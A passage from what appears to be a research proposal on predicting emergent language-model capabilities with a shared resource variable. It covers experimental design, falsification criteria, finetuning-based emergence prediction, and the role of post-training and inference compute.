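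Runs that never succeed have to stay in the analysis. They show that a threshold lies beyond the tested range, and dropping them would make thresholds look lower than they are. A survival model like Kataria's can include them. More seeds also make it easier to tell whether a task is failing consistently or succeeding occasionally. If a task has a 45% chance of success in each run, all five runs will still fail about 5% of the time. With 20 seeds, the success rate would have to be as low as about 14% for all the runs to fail that often, which is why the budget includes extra seeds for the two smallest sizes.

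### A second corpus and architecture

A shared R could hold for only one corpus, so the second grid would use a corpus with much more computer code but identical planted text. If the exponent ratios for the planted tasks change, the surrounding text must be responsible. The third grid would return to the first corpus and replace the transformer with Mamba.

Earlier results suggest that the corpus will matter more than the architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the corpus altered the relationship between losses much more than changing the architecture did. Hu and colleagues found that S-shaped curves based on average loss had about four times as much error on new model families as on new seeds of familiar ones. Those families differed in corpus, size and architecture, so we can't tell which difference caused the increase.

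### Results that would decide each claim

Researchers should set the boundaries between these outcomes before the main runs, using a small pilot to measure the noise. A reasonable standard for claim 2 is that the predicted threshold is typically within a factor of two of the measured one.

| Claim | Supports it | Weakens it | Refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each task has its own R | A formula with few constants predicts combinations left out of the fit about as well as the noise between seeds allows | The formula works only in the middle of the grid | Models with equal R clearly differ in success, whichever of the three forms researchers use |
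| 2. All tasks share one R | Exponents from lookups predict thresholds for rules, benchmarks, images and the larger models | Each corpus or architecture needs its own exponents, or rank 2 predicts slightly better | Two models reverse their order on two tasks, both still rising with R, and the reversal recurs across seeds |
| 3. All tasks share a curve shape | The start of a new task's curve predicts the rest | The prediction works for planted tasks but fails for natural benchmarks | Tasks with known limits have curves that no shift and stretch can align, by more than the measurement error |

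A failed test of claim 1 would refute only the formulas tried, since someone could always propose another. A rank reversal is stronger evidence because it rules out every formula for a shared R. Support for the claim would extend only to the model sizes and tasks tested. A shared R among models with up to 1 billion parameters would still need testing in much larger ones.

### Tasks beyond the largest model

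Models will probably stay at chance on some tasks throughout the grid. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate when such tasks will become possible. Fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, meaning those with higher pretraining loss, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

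They describe performance with a flat line that turns upwards at a loss of E:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the starting level and A is the slope after the turn. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E(n) = k × (log n)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and fitted both formulas together for each task. They then reduced n in the fitted formulas to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to predict where the turning point would be without fine-tuning.

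On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the predictions were within 0.1 of the true turning point in loss, and often much closer. In some cases, the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. But an error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large difference in compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes at least 5.5 times the compute. An error of 0.02 would correspond to a factor of about 1.4.

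### Post-training and inference compute

The same results show why an R based only on pretraining can't predict the abilities of a finished product, since the number and type of fine-tuning examples are resources too. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on text that included 3% synthetic documents, which contained definitions of endings and questions about them. After 50 million tokens, the model wrote 56% of unseen combinations correctly, up from near zero. By the end, the loss on general text had changed by less than 0.001, so pretraining loss would not have revealed this transition. In related experiments on larger models, such training did not reliably improve results on other tests of combining rules.

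Researchers could also fine-tune every model in the grid on the same few hundred examples of each task. If the tasks still share one R after fine-tuning, the thresholds will change but the exponent ratios will stay equal across tasks.

Inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, is harder to combine with the other resources. If a model makes independent attempts and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 64% chance over 20 attempts. While success is rare, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the odds on every task. Doubling R, however, may double the odds on one task and quadruple them on another with a narrower transition from failure to success. Doubling the attempts would then have the same effect as doubling R on the first task, but only the effect of a 1.4-fold increase in R on the second. Even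 if one variable perfectly captured the effect of pretraining resources on every task, repeated attempts would require a second variable unless all tasks had equally wide transitions.
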